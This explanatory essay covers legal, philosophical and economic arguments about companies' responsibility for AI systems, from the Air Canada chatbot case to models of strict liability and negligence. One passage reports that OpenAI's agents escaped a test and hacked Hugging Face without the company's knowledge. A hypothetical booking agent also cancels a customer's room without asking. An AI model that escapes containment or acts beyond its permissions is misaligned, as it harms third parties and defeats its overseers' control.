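# Software companies' responsibility for the AI systems they release, and whether those systems can be controlled

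## Who answers for an AI system, and what controlling one means

Software companies now release artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose behaviour they cannot fully specify in advance. People disagree about whether a company must answer for harm its system causes when the company neither intended nor predicted that harm, and whether holding companies responsible leads them to control their systems better.

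In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of the website, excluded claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the adjudicator understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The adjudicator rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars.

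The chatbot was probably not AI in the current sense. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article for Canadian lawyers in the National Magazine, reports that an airline spokesperson said the chatbot dated from before generative AI became available. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence about how it worked. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether the same argument would succeed for a system whose maker wrote none of its replies.

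### How a trained model differs from written software

Courts have long held companies responsible for what their computers do, on the assumption that people wrote the instructions. In 1972, a US appeals court bound an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault" (quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's commentary on that case; Sookman, 2024).

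That assumption suits software in which a programmer spells out each response. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares such software to a vending machine, where a coin and a button produce a drink, and contrasts it with a spam filter that forms its own sorting rules from examples of good and bad mail. (Herbosch himself thinks the contrast changes less in law than many scholars suppose.)

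Large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, take the spam filter's approach much further. A model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine its output. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set those weights. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards outputs that match people's preferences. The result is a very long list of numbers, with no refund policy written on any line. A developer who wants to know how the model will answer a grieving passenger has to test it with the same question in different words,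 because a good answer to one phrasing does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

A language model can also give different answers to the same request. It produces text in pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software picks one partly at random. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but outputs still vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical requests at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9 per cent with llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run differed.

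*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, attributes much of the variation that remains at temperature zero to rounding. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. One such difference can change which token the model chooses, and so change everything after it. According to msuiche's *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, the company sent 1,000 identical requests to one large model and got 80 different outputs, which agreed for the first 102 tokens.

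Engineers can fix this part of the problem by forcing the same order of addition whatever the load, though this slows the system somewhat. The fix makes outputs repeatable but doesn't help developers foresee them. A model can give every passenger the same wrong refund rule even if its developer never thought to ask it about refunds. Repeatability may matter more to the injured party, who has to prove what the system produced, as Moffatt could with a saved screenshot.

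### From model developer to user

A customer who types into a chatbot is usually using the work of several companies. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched news reports, press releases and company blogs for links between organisations in the industry, from chip makers to end users, and identified about 9,700 organisations. Their search started from 36 model providers, so it best covers the organisations connected to large firms. One firm often has several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other companies and runs its own chatbot.

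A model such as GPT-5 is different from a system such as ChatGPT, in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A developer is a company that trains a model or builds a system around one. A deployer is an organisation that puts the system to use, such as an airline, whether or not it built any of it. Usage varies, which causes some confusion. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider", and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for an intermediate firm that adapts a model for a particular purpose.

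Each party can change something different. Each also lacks knowledge that others have, as Reed and colleagues stress in their Microsoft-funded paper.

| Party | What it can change | What it often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, feedback, weights, terms of access | How customers will use the model |
| Application builder | Further training, standing instructions, tools, filters | Faults that the model developer knows of but has not passed on |
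| Deployer | Where the system runs, what it may do there, which staff check it | Instructions and faults from further up the chain |
| User | The request, and whether to rely on the answer | Almost everything behind the screen |

Often someone other than the user experiences the system's action without having had any part in producing it. Reed and colleagues call this person the recipient. A recipient, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's system, cannot change what the system does.

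To extend an example in *AI Supply Chains* (2025), suppose one organisation trains a language model and the maker of a healthcare app trains it further. If the app then gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the original training, the added training or only the combination, and neither company may be able to see how the other trained the model. Any organisation in the chain can also add a system prompt, a text that the model receives with every request, which makes the fault even harder to trace. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that deployers and users are often unaware of prompts that others have added. Lawyers who spoke to the National Magazine expected that in court the deployer would call the product defective and the developer would reply that the deployer had trained it badly.

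A developer also decides how much control over a model to keep after releasing it. Under closed access, outsiders use the model only through an interface that the developer runs, and the developer can change or withdraw the model. An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights, modify them and run them elsewhere, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

### What "responsible" can mean

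The claim that Air Canada was responsible for the false refund rule could mean that the airline caused Moffatt's loss, deserved blame, owed an explanation, or owed money. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to set out conditions for each meaning.

Porter and colleagues set the fewest conditions for causing a harm. An actor is a cause if its conduct was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Several actors can meet this test at once, including the airline for putting the chatbot online, whoever wrote its replies, and even Moffatt for relying on them. It makes sense to ask an actor for its reasons only if it also could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame further requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty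 or of the care and respect that people expect of one another. Porter and colleagues call this liability to blame "accountability". The word more commonly means having to explain one's conduct to others and bear consequences for it. Accountability in this institutional sense can require less, since a regulator may demand an incident report from a company before anyone knows whether it could have foreseen the harm.

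Liability, the obligation to pay compensation, depends on legal rules that do not closely track blame. In negligence, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company must pay however careful it was. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) points to vicarious responsibility, which can fall on someone who did not help cause the harm. The usual example is an employer who must pay for an employee's wrong.

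The tribunal in Moffatt's case decided Air Canada's legal liability without considering whether anyone there deserved moral blame. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and ordered compensation, although it never received an account of how the chatbot worked. Blame can also fall on a person who had little power over the system. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability. Porter and colleagues write that the driver was negligent but that the engineering was also poor. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit.

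On this account, an AI system can cause harm and engineers can assign it tasks, but it cannot deserve blame or owe compensation, because no legal system recognises it as a legal person and it cannot choose to act differently.

### The parts of control

Blame depends on control, and some developers interviewed for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) said they weren't accountable for a technology because they couldn't control it after its development. Asked whether a system would still work in ten years, one said "it's not under our control".

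A company controls an AI system to the extent that it can predict what the system will do, limit what it can do, monitor what it does, stop it, and correct its faults so that they do not return. Regulators already divide the task in a similar way. Reed and colleagues found four stages of governance in the regimes they studied: identifying risks, putting safeguards in place, monitoring for failures, and correcting them.

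Air Canada had some of these abilities but not others. It did not predict the false refund rule. Nothing in the decision suggests that it was looking for such errors, or that it noticed this one before 5 February 2023, when Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the conversation, almost three months after it took place. Three days later a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. So the company was able to correct the error once it was told. Presumably it could also have limited the chatbot by having it answer every question about fares with a link to the official page, or stopped it by taking it off the website.

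A trained model is harder to correct than conventional software. Its developer can retrain it, filter its output or change its standing instructions, but there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. Bengio and colleagues judge that fixing problems after deployment disrupts operations and that current measures have limited effect. A developer can easily stop a model that runs on its own servers, but can't stop it once other people have copies of its weights.

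The hardest AI systems to predict are agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools with little human direction. The user sets the goal and the agent selects the means, so its actions can surprise everyone involved. Reed and colleagues conclude that rules built on human foresight may become increasingly unworkable for such systems. They seem right about foresight, but a company that cannot predict an agent still has some control over it, because the company can decide which tools to connect it to and whether to leave it running.

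### Release, internal use and testing

A company can release an AI system to customers, use it for its own work, or run it only in tests, and its duties may differ among the three. When it releases a system, customers choose the uses, and a contract sets some of the terms between them and the company. When it uses a system internally, the company is developer, deployer and user at once, and has no customer to share the responsibility with. A company tests a system to find out what it does, so it would be odd to fault the company merely for not knowing yet. Because it cannot yet predict the system's behavior, it has to rely on limiting, monitoring and stopping the system.

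OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, without OpenAI's knowledge. Legal experts in a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express thought the developer is fairly clearly liable for harm during testing, since a careless customer is unlikely to be at fault. They thought liability is less clear for open-source models, which other people can change after release.

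### Selling "as is"

Software companies have traditionally dealt with the risk of faults by contract. A typical licence supplies the program "as is", meaning the buyer accepts any faults and the seller promises nothing about how well it will work. Other clauses exclude damages or cap them, often at the price paid. The MIT License, used for much free software, disclaims warranties and excludes liability in a few lines.

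The custom is defensible. The vendor of a general-purpose program cannot know whether a customer will use it for a school newsletter or a hospital payroll. The customer, who knows the intended use, can test the program, insure against failure or pay extra for a warranty. Much free software might never appear if its developers were liable for every loss it caused. AI companies have adopted the same custom, and Sookman observes that terms of service commonly disclaim both false outputs and liability for them.

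A disclaimer only helps a company that can prove its terms. Air Canada invoked conditions in its tariff but did not produce the relevant part, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the airline had not proven a contractual defence. A company also cannot use a disclaimer to escape its consumer-protection duties altogether, according to a comment in The Stack's *In “remarkable” court submission, Air Canada argued its chatbot is responsible*. The wording of disclaimers between businesses depends partly on bargaining power. Kirsten Thompson, a technology lawyer, told the National Magazine that buyers of a new technology do not at first understand what they are buying, and push back against suppliers over time.

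The more basic limit is that a contract ordinarily binds only the people who agree to it. A company usually hasn't accepted a licence for somebody else's AI agent that breaks into its servers, nor has a job applicant for the employer's system that rejects them. Their claims have to rest on duties that exist without any agreement.

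## Arguments about responsibility for behaviour nobody predicted

A company whose AI agent breaks into a stranger's servers may truthfully say that nobody there expected it. Philosophers discussed this defence long before anyone sold AI agents. They mostly ask whether anyone deserves blame for the damage.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

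1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. The makers of a learning machine do not have enough control over what it learns to do.
3. Its operators do not have enough control either.
4. So nobody is responsible for harm that results from what it has learned.

Drawing on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, Matthias takes control to mean that a person knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives based on them. Owners of ordinary machines meet this condition quite well, because a manual describes what the device will do and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the owner. If a man burns down his house with a candle, people blame him. If the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer, because nobody expects candles to explode. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm,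 when each radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, people blame nobody and share the cost.

Matthias argues that makers of learning machines lack this control because they do not write what a neural network has learned and cannot read it from the weights. Some machines also keep learning after delivery. He imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average. But the lifts learn by trial and error, so some errors are part of the design, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one.

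Operators often have less information than the machine or react more slowly. Nobody can supervise sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building moment by moment. Matthias also considers a system for diagnosing lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. The system would be pointless if a pathologist had to check every diagnosis. He thinks society will not give up such machines, so the responsibility gap will widen.

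A current chatbot fits this account less well than the lifts do. Its developer usually freezes the weights before release, so customers get the model the developer tested, although the instructions and tools around it may differ. Matthias's point about unreadable weights still applies. His point about the influence of the environment applies most strongly to agents, which act on web pages and messages their developers have never seen.

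In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, writing that users, developers and deployers lack complete control over them. But hardly anyone has complete control over the things they answer for, such as their dogs or employees. Matthias needs the stronger claim that makers lack *sufficient* control, and his case for it depends a good deal on how he treats statistics. In a footnote, he imagines a maker who knows that 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. He dismisses this knowledge as irrelevant to responsibility because it does not rule out errors.

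In the lung cancer case, the programmer has deliberately made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in exchange. Matthias thinks the programmer has done his best and so can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms. That seems too hasty, because the programmer chose how often they would occur. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) discuss a tumour detector that is 94 per cent accurate, and object to treating the remaining errors as a fixed property of the technology when people decided to accept them.

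Controlling an error rate is different from controlling each error. Suppose careless engineers build a system that gives six patients false alarms, when a carefully built one would have given only four. Two of the six then have a grievance against the engineers that the other four lack, but nobody can tell which two.

### Why nobody steps forward

Sometimes a person is to blame for a harm, but nobody can find out who. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, made this point about conventional software in 1994 and again in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She holds that people are blameworthy if they helped cause a harm and were at fault, for example through recklessness or lack of care. She describes four barriers that hide who meets these conditions or let those people avoid answering for the harm. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later extended her account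 to trained models.

To apply the barriers to a present-day release, suppose a travel company launches a booking agent built on another firm's language model. A customer asks the agent to find her a cheaper hotel. It cancels her existing booking before checking for other rooms, and every other hotel in town is full.

Nissenbaum calls one barrier to accountability "many hands". Her main example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed patients in six known incidents between 1985 and 1987, three of them fatal. The software contained at least two significant coding errors. Some of the code came from earlier models, whose mechanical safety locks had kept its faults from hurting anyone. The designers of the Therac-25 left those locks out. The manufacturer had also exaggerated the machine's reliability, and in at least two cases the hospital had been negligent.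 No individual was both an obvious cause of the overdoses and the person who made the decisions. Nissenbaum concludes that this made blame hard to assign, but warns against inferring that nobody was to blame.

Something similar could happen with the cancelled room. The model developer may have trained the model to finish tasks without asking questions, a contractor may have written its instructions, and the travel company connected it to the cancellation tool. Agents that hire people involve even more parties. On RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, Krook found an advertisement for someone to meet an agent's user outside Soho House in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. A person who accepts such an errand cannot tell whether it is part of a larger plan.

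The word "bug" can also protect people from blame. Programmers regard bugs as inevitable, so others come to treat the resulting harm as nobody's fault. Nissenbaum compares two engineering disasters. Analysts tend to blame nobody for the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, because its design followed the best knowledge of the day. But critics blame NASA for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, because the agency launched it despite known limitations of its O-ring seals. People who call every software failure a bug will miss the cases where, as with Challenger, someone went ahead despite a known problem.

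As Cooper and colleagues concede, AI companies have a better version of this excuse, because even a well-made model produces some errors. The travel company can truthfully tell its customer that language models sometimes make mistakes, but that doesn't explain why the agent was able to cancel her room without asking her.

People also blame the computer itself. When software takes over a job such as approving loans, they tend to blame it for mistakes they would once have blamed on a loan officer. Of 29 computer science students interviewed by Friedman and Millett (1995), 21 per cent consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. But Nissenbaum points out that nobody excuses a murderer because the bullet was the more direct cause of death. If the travel company says that its agent "decided" to cancel the room, it is making roughly the argument that Air Canada made about its chatbot,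 a defence that California now forbids.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Companies that license software "as is" usually also claim strong property rights in it. Nissenbaum objects that owners are generally responsible for what they own, as when someone's Doberman escapes and bites a passer-by, and that they are usually in the best position to control it. The model developer in the example can refuse an outside audit by citing trade secrecy, which keeps the customer from learning what went wrong, while its terms exclude liability for the customer's loss. Nissenbaum's objection has less force against a developer who gives a model away, earns nothing from it and cannot recall the copies.

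None of these barriers supports Matthias's conclusion that nobody is responsible. Nissenbaum would presume that someone is accountable unless a careful investigation finds otherwise. That presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, which usually holds the records an investigator would need.

### The decision to release

A company that releases an unpredictable system usually knows that it is unpredictable, and many critics think this is enough to answer Matthias. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he hits someone, but people blame him because he was sober when he started drinking with his car outside. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for the idea that a person without control at the time of a harm can still be responsible because of an earlier choice. Critics who use this argument accept that responsibility requires control, but say that makers have it because they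 control the release.

Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. But he calls this "a different point" from responsibility for what a lift did, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

The difference between responsibility for releasing a risky system and responsibility for the harm it causes matters when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose two companies release equally risky agents after equally poor testing, and only one agent ever hurts anybody. If the companies deserve blame only for their decisions to release, they deserve it equally. People who think the company whose agent hurt somebody deserves more blame must hold it responsible for the injury as well as for the risk.

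Tracing blame back to an earlier decision works poorly when nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. Suppose a voice assistant's tone makes one brand of hospital pump restart, by a mechanism that no engineer has ever recorded. The developer knew in a general way that its assistant might surprise it, but that isn't enough for blame. Otherwise, parents would deserve blame for anything their children did as adults, because parents know that children are unpredictable. So Matthias seems right that nobody is to blame for the first pump failure. But nobody was to blame for the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge either, and no learning machine was involved. Nobody is to blame in such cases because people's knowledge is limited, and learning machines are only one source of such cases.

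If the developer hears about the pump and leaves the assistant running, it has chosen a risk that it understands. In the Therac-25 case, a patient sued in 1985, and the manufacturer made no special effort to tell other clinics that used the machine.

Most of the AI harms that worry people are easier to foresee than this, at least in outline. Anyone who connects an agent to a cancellation tool can foresee that it will sometimes cancel the wrong booking, even though nobody at the travel company predicted that its agent would cancel this customer's room on this night. Philosophers have disagreed about whether that is enough to make someone responsible. Manuel Vargas objected in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that tracing often leads back to a moment when the person could not have foreseen the outcome. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that the person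 need only have been able to foresee the general sort of outcome, not its details.

A sensible test of how broadly to describe a harm is whether the description would have helped the company choose a precaution. "The agent may cancel the wrong booking" meets this test because it suggests asking the customer to confirm. "The agent will cancel this room on Friday" is too specific, since nobody could have known it. "The agent may do something harmful" gives less guidance, because it covers harm involving a hospital pump as well as a hotel room. Even so, a company that expects surprises it can't name has reason to monitor its system and keep the ability to stop it.

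The developers' best argument is that a company may not deserve blame even for a foreseeable harm, because releasing the system may have been the right decision. For example, a diagnostic machine may save many lives in a clinic without a pathologist, even though it produces some false alarms. Its developer could test it thoroughly and warn the clinic, and still know that some healthy patients will receive a terrifying diagnosis. Those patients can reasonably reply that the developer chose the risk and earned money from it, while they had no say and no means of testing the machine. Their argument seems a strong reason to compensate them, though not much of a reason to condemn the developer.

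Tracing also requires evidence about who chose what, and AI agents make that evidence harder to obtain. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the goals a system pursued, what it was able to predict, and the safeguards around it, and treat these as evidence of human intent, foresight and care. A court would then draw a graph of the influences among developers, deployers, users and AI systems, and use it to divide the blame. The proposal would help most where people left traces of their choices in the system, such as a safeguard that somebody switched off, and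 less in the case of the hospital pump, where there would be no such choice to find.

### Meaningful human control

Tracing means starting from a harm and looking back for a responsible person. A company could instead design its system so that a responsible person can always be found. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, develop this idea from the principle, found in debates about autonomous weapons, that humans and not computers should ultimately remain in control. They set two conditions for such control.

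The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human "along the chain of design and operation". That person should understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

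Neither condition requires somebody to approve every action. Suppose the hotel customer had mentioned that she was travelling to a funeral. An agent that still risked losing her room to save 20 dollars would fail the tracking condition, even if an employee was watching it. The agent could meet the condition without supervision if it kept the room because of the funeral.

Older automated systems often had no way to take in a reason such as a funeral. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) notes that a computer making decisions can process only the sorts of data it is equipped to receive. A language model can take in almost anything a customer types, including news of a funeral, but the developer still can't be sure that the model will give that news the right weight in every conversation.

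Like Matthias, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that responsibility requires control, and they rely on Fischer and Ravizza's theory. But they disagree that makers and operators must lose control as machines learn, because they think engineers and organisations can prevent the loss by design. For current models this is partly a hope, because the tracking condition requires a system to respond reliably to moral reasons, and reliability across unfamiliar situations is the hardest thing for developers to establish.

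### The moral crumple zone

The tracing condition is also easy to fake. The travel company could appoint an employee to approve cancellations, have her review 400 an hour, and name her as the responsible human. If a customer complained, the company could point out that an employee had approved the cancellation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked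 the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, lost control. Elish argues that accounts of the accidents concentrated on the operators' mistakes and paid too little attention to the systems that had made those mistakes likely.

The prosecution of the safety driver after the Uber crash in Arizona fits fairly well with Elish's description of how blame can move to an operator. She works from a few well-known accidents, which show how this can happen but not how often it does. Experiments on whom people blame are better suited to that question.

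Elish does not dispute Matthias's premises, but her work casts doubt on the consequences he expects. He worried both that nobody would be responsible and that society would unjustly hold people responsible for machines they could not control. Elish's cases suggest that the second problem may be more common in practice. Even when nobody had much control, the public may still blame someone, often a low-ranking employee.

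### Whether there is a gap at all

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), deny that there are responsibility gaps, cases where blame is appropriate but there is nobody to blame. They argue that some harms caused by autonomous machines are blameless, such as the loss of a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and that blame for the rest belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who should have acted differently.

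One proposal is to speak of control gaps instead of responsibility gaps. On this view, developers should build an autonomous machine so that its risk is morally acceptable, which requires it to behave enough like an agent guided by moral reasons. A machine that doesn't has a control gap. For example, a travel company's AI booking agent has one from the day the company lets it cancel rooms without confirmation, whether or not any customer has yet lost a room. Engineers can look for such a gap before release and try to close it, which is a considerable practical advantage. The new term does not help with the difficult part, which is deciding how much risk is acceptable.

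Someone who believes responsibility gaps exist could answer by comparing the machine with the person it replaced. If a human travel agent had carelessly cancelled the room, the customer could have blamed him. When a machine does his job and the company has taken reasonable care, she has nobody to blame for the same mistake, and that is a further loss to her even if no one has wronged her. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can accept this and still deny that anyone is escaping blame they deserve. The disagreement is then partly about what "gap" should mean.

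In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard challenges the argument at an earlier step by rejecting the idea of a single kind of responsibility with one strict requirement of control. People hold each other responsible by attributing actions to someone's character, asking for reasons, and imposing sanctions, and they adapt these practices to new circumstances. This part of his argument is persuasive, since a customer can reasonably demand an explanation from the travel company even if nobody there could have predicted the cancellation.

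He also suggests, less convincingly, that these flexible practices can extend to technological systems themselves. A developer can correct or shut down a model, but this differs from getting an answer from someone who understands the complaint. Extending the practices to systems could also encourage the habit of blaming the computer that Nissenbaum warned about, and a company might be content for customers to direct their anger at its chatbot.

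### From blame to legal rules

These arguments can do a lot to settle who can fairly be blamed. They count against the company that ignored a known fault, and in favour of the employee who had to approve 400 cancellations an hour. They are much less useful for choosing a rule about who pays, partly because blame cannot be divided like money. Nissenbaum observes that splitting compensation among several people reduces what each pays, but each person to blame for a death is fully accountable for it, even if others are too.

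Opposite views about blame can lead to similar rules. Krook believes agents create a responsibility gap, and proposes strict liability for developers when their systems cause public harm. Cooper and colleagues think people are often to blame but hard to identify, and they also favour strict liability, for those best placed to prevent the harm.

Cooper and colleagues add that strict liability would motivate those actors to take extraordinary care. This is a prediction about behaviour, which a theory of blame cannot confirm. Under that rule, the travel company might add a confirmation step, but it might also buy insurance and change nothing, withdraw an agent that most customers found useful, or go bankrupt after the first large claim. Its choice will depend largely on what each option costs.

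## Economic models of liability, reputation and care

Economists who study accidents mostly ask what a company will do if it compares the cost of a precaution with the cost of going without it, rather than who is to blame. Much of their standard model comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, who surveys the field in *Liability for Accidents* (2005).

### The accident model

Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the size of the harm. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Averaged over many such companies, accidents cost each one p(x)h, which economists call the expected harm. Society does best if the company chooses x to minimise

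x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Shavell writes x* for this best level of care.

Suppose a developer could add a control to its AI agent, such as a monitor that halts the agent when it tries to leave the systems assigned to it. The control costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This reduces the expected harm from $2 million to $0.5 million. The developer should therefore buy the control, because it prevents $1.5 million in expected harm for $1 million.

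Under strict liability the developer pays for every accident, so its costs are the same as society's and it buys the control. Under negligence, if the court requires the control, a developer that has it spends $1 million and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Without it, the developer expects to pay $2 million, so it buys the control under this rule too. John Prather Brown proved in 1973 that both rules produce the best level of care if courts set the right standard and injurers pay for all the harm.

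Courts need less information under strict liability, because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence, they must also determine how much care the company took and how much would have been best. They can't observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, which is Shavell's example. For a developer, it might be how hard its engineers look for faults that no standard test covers. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell counts this as a main advantage of strict liability, because a company that always pays for the harm it causes has a reason to take every useful precaution, including those a court could never police. Courts also make mistakes when they judge care. A developer that can't predict the standard a court will apply may take too much care to avoid liability, and one that knows the standard is too low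 will do just enough to meet it.

The two rules also lead to different amounts of risky activity, as Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed. Let z be the number of times a company engages in an activity, such as releasing AI products, and b(z) its benefit from doing so. Society does best if the company maximises

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

A company should keep adding products until the benefit of one more has fallen to x* + p(x*)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the company pays both, but under negligence a careful company pays only x*, so it releases too many products.

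In the example, each product with the control costs the developer $1 million in care and still leaves $0.5 million of expected harm. If a product would earn $1.2 million before those costs, the developer releases it under negligence and keeps $0.2 million, while other people bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for that harm and would expect to lose $0.3 million, so it drops the product.

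Shavell's 1980 analysis leaves out legal costs, fairness between rich and poor, and any dislike of risk. *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (Franzoni, 2015) adds dislike of risk and finds that strict liability does better when harms are unrelated and victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the injurer does, while negligence does better when harms are correlated and there are many victims. The second case may describe AI well, because thousands of customers can run the same model. One fault could hurt them all in the same week, and strict liability would put that whole risk on one developer.

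### When much of the harm goes unpaid

Injured people often recover nothing. They may not know that an AI system was involved, may be unable to prove whose it was, or may find that a lawsuit costs more than they lost. Suppose the developer in the example ends up paying for only 40 per cent of such harm. Under strict liability, the control now saves the developer $0.6 million but costs $1 million, so the developer skips it. The developer would also skip the control under negligence, because going without it costs only $0.8 million on average.

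Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages. If a company pays with probability q, the court should award h/q. Here that means multiplying damages by 1/0.4, or 2.5. The developer then pays $250 million in 40 per cent of cases, which averages $100 million per accident, and the control is again worth $1.5 million to it. (A multiple of about 1.7 would be enough to sell this particular control, but only 2.5 gives the developer the right incentive for every control it might consider.)

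Shavell would reserve higher damages for injurers who are likely to escape liability, such as a firm that dumps toxic waste at night. Multiplying damages for an accident that everybody notices would lead potential injurers to take too much care. But a court has to estimate how likely an injurer was to escape liability, and it knows least about the cases that never reach it.

A loss of reputation could also make up the shortfall. Suppose each accident costs the developer R in lost business, on top of the $40 million it pays on average. The control prevents an accident 1.5 per cent of the time, so it saves the developer 1.5 per cent of ($40 million + R). This saving reaches $1 million when R is about $27 million, assuming that every accident becomes public. If only those that lead to payment become public, the developer would have to lose about $67 million in business from each of these.

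### Harm larger than the company

If the harm rises to $10 billion and the cost of the control to $100 million, the control is still worth buying, because it would prevent $150 million in expected harm. But a developer with total assets of $2 billion can't lose more than that. For this developer, the control has a 1.5 per cent chance of preventing a $2 billion loss, which is worth $30 million, so the developer skips it.

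Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Multiplying the damages doesn't give it more reason to take care, since it has nothing more to pay with. Nor does the threat to its reputation if the $2 billion already includes the value of its good name, because the company cannot lose that value twice.

Negligence can work a little better here, because a careful company avoids ruinous damages altogether. A developer with $2 billion in assets would pay up to $40 million for a control that a court required, compared with $30 million under strict liability. A control that costs $100 million would be worth buying only if the developer had at least $5 billion in assets under negligence, or about $6.7 billion under strict liability.

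In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan makes this one of his arguments for negligence liability. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns below show what his figures imply.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer under strict liability |
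|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. If a court applying negligence required the advanced regime, the developer would comply, since $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million under the basic regime. The comprehensive regime is best for society, but if the court required it, the developer would choose the basic one instead. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger regimes. By his figures, the incentive is enough only for the advanced one, because the developer expects to lose just $100 million even if it does nothing.

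He adds that the liability rule may also affect office politics, which the arithmetic doesn't include. Under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best testing practices offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer can't say that, and people who are less sensitive to the risk may end up making more of the decisions.

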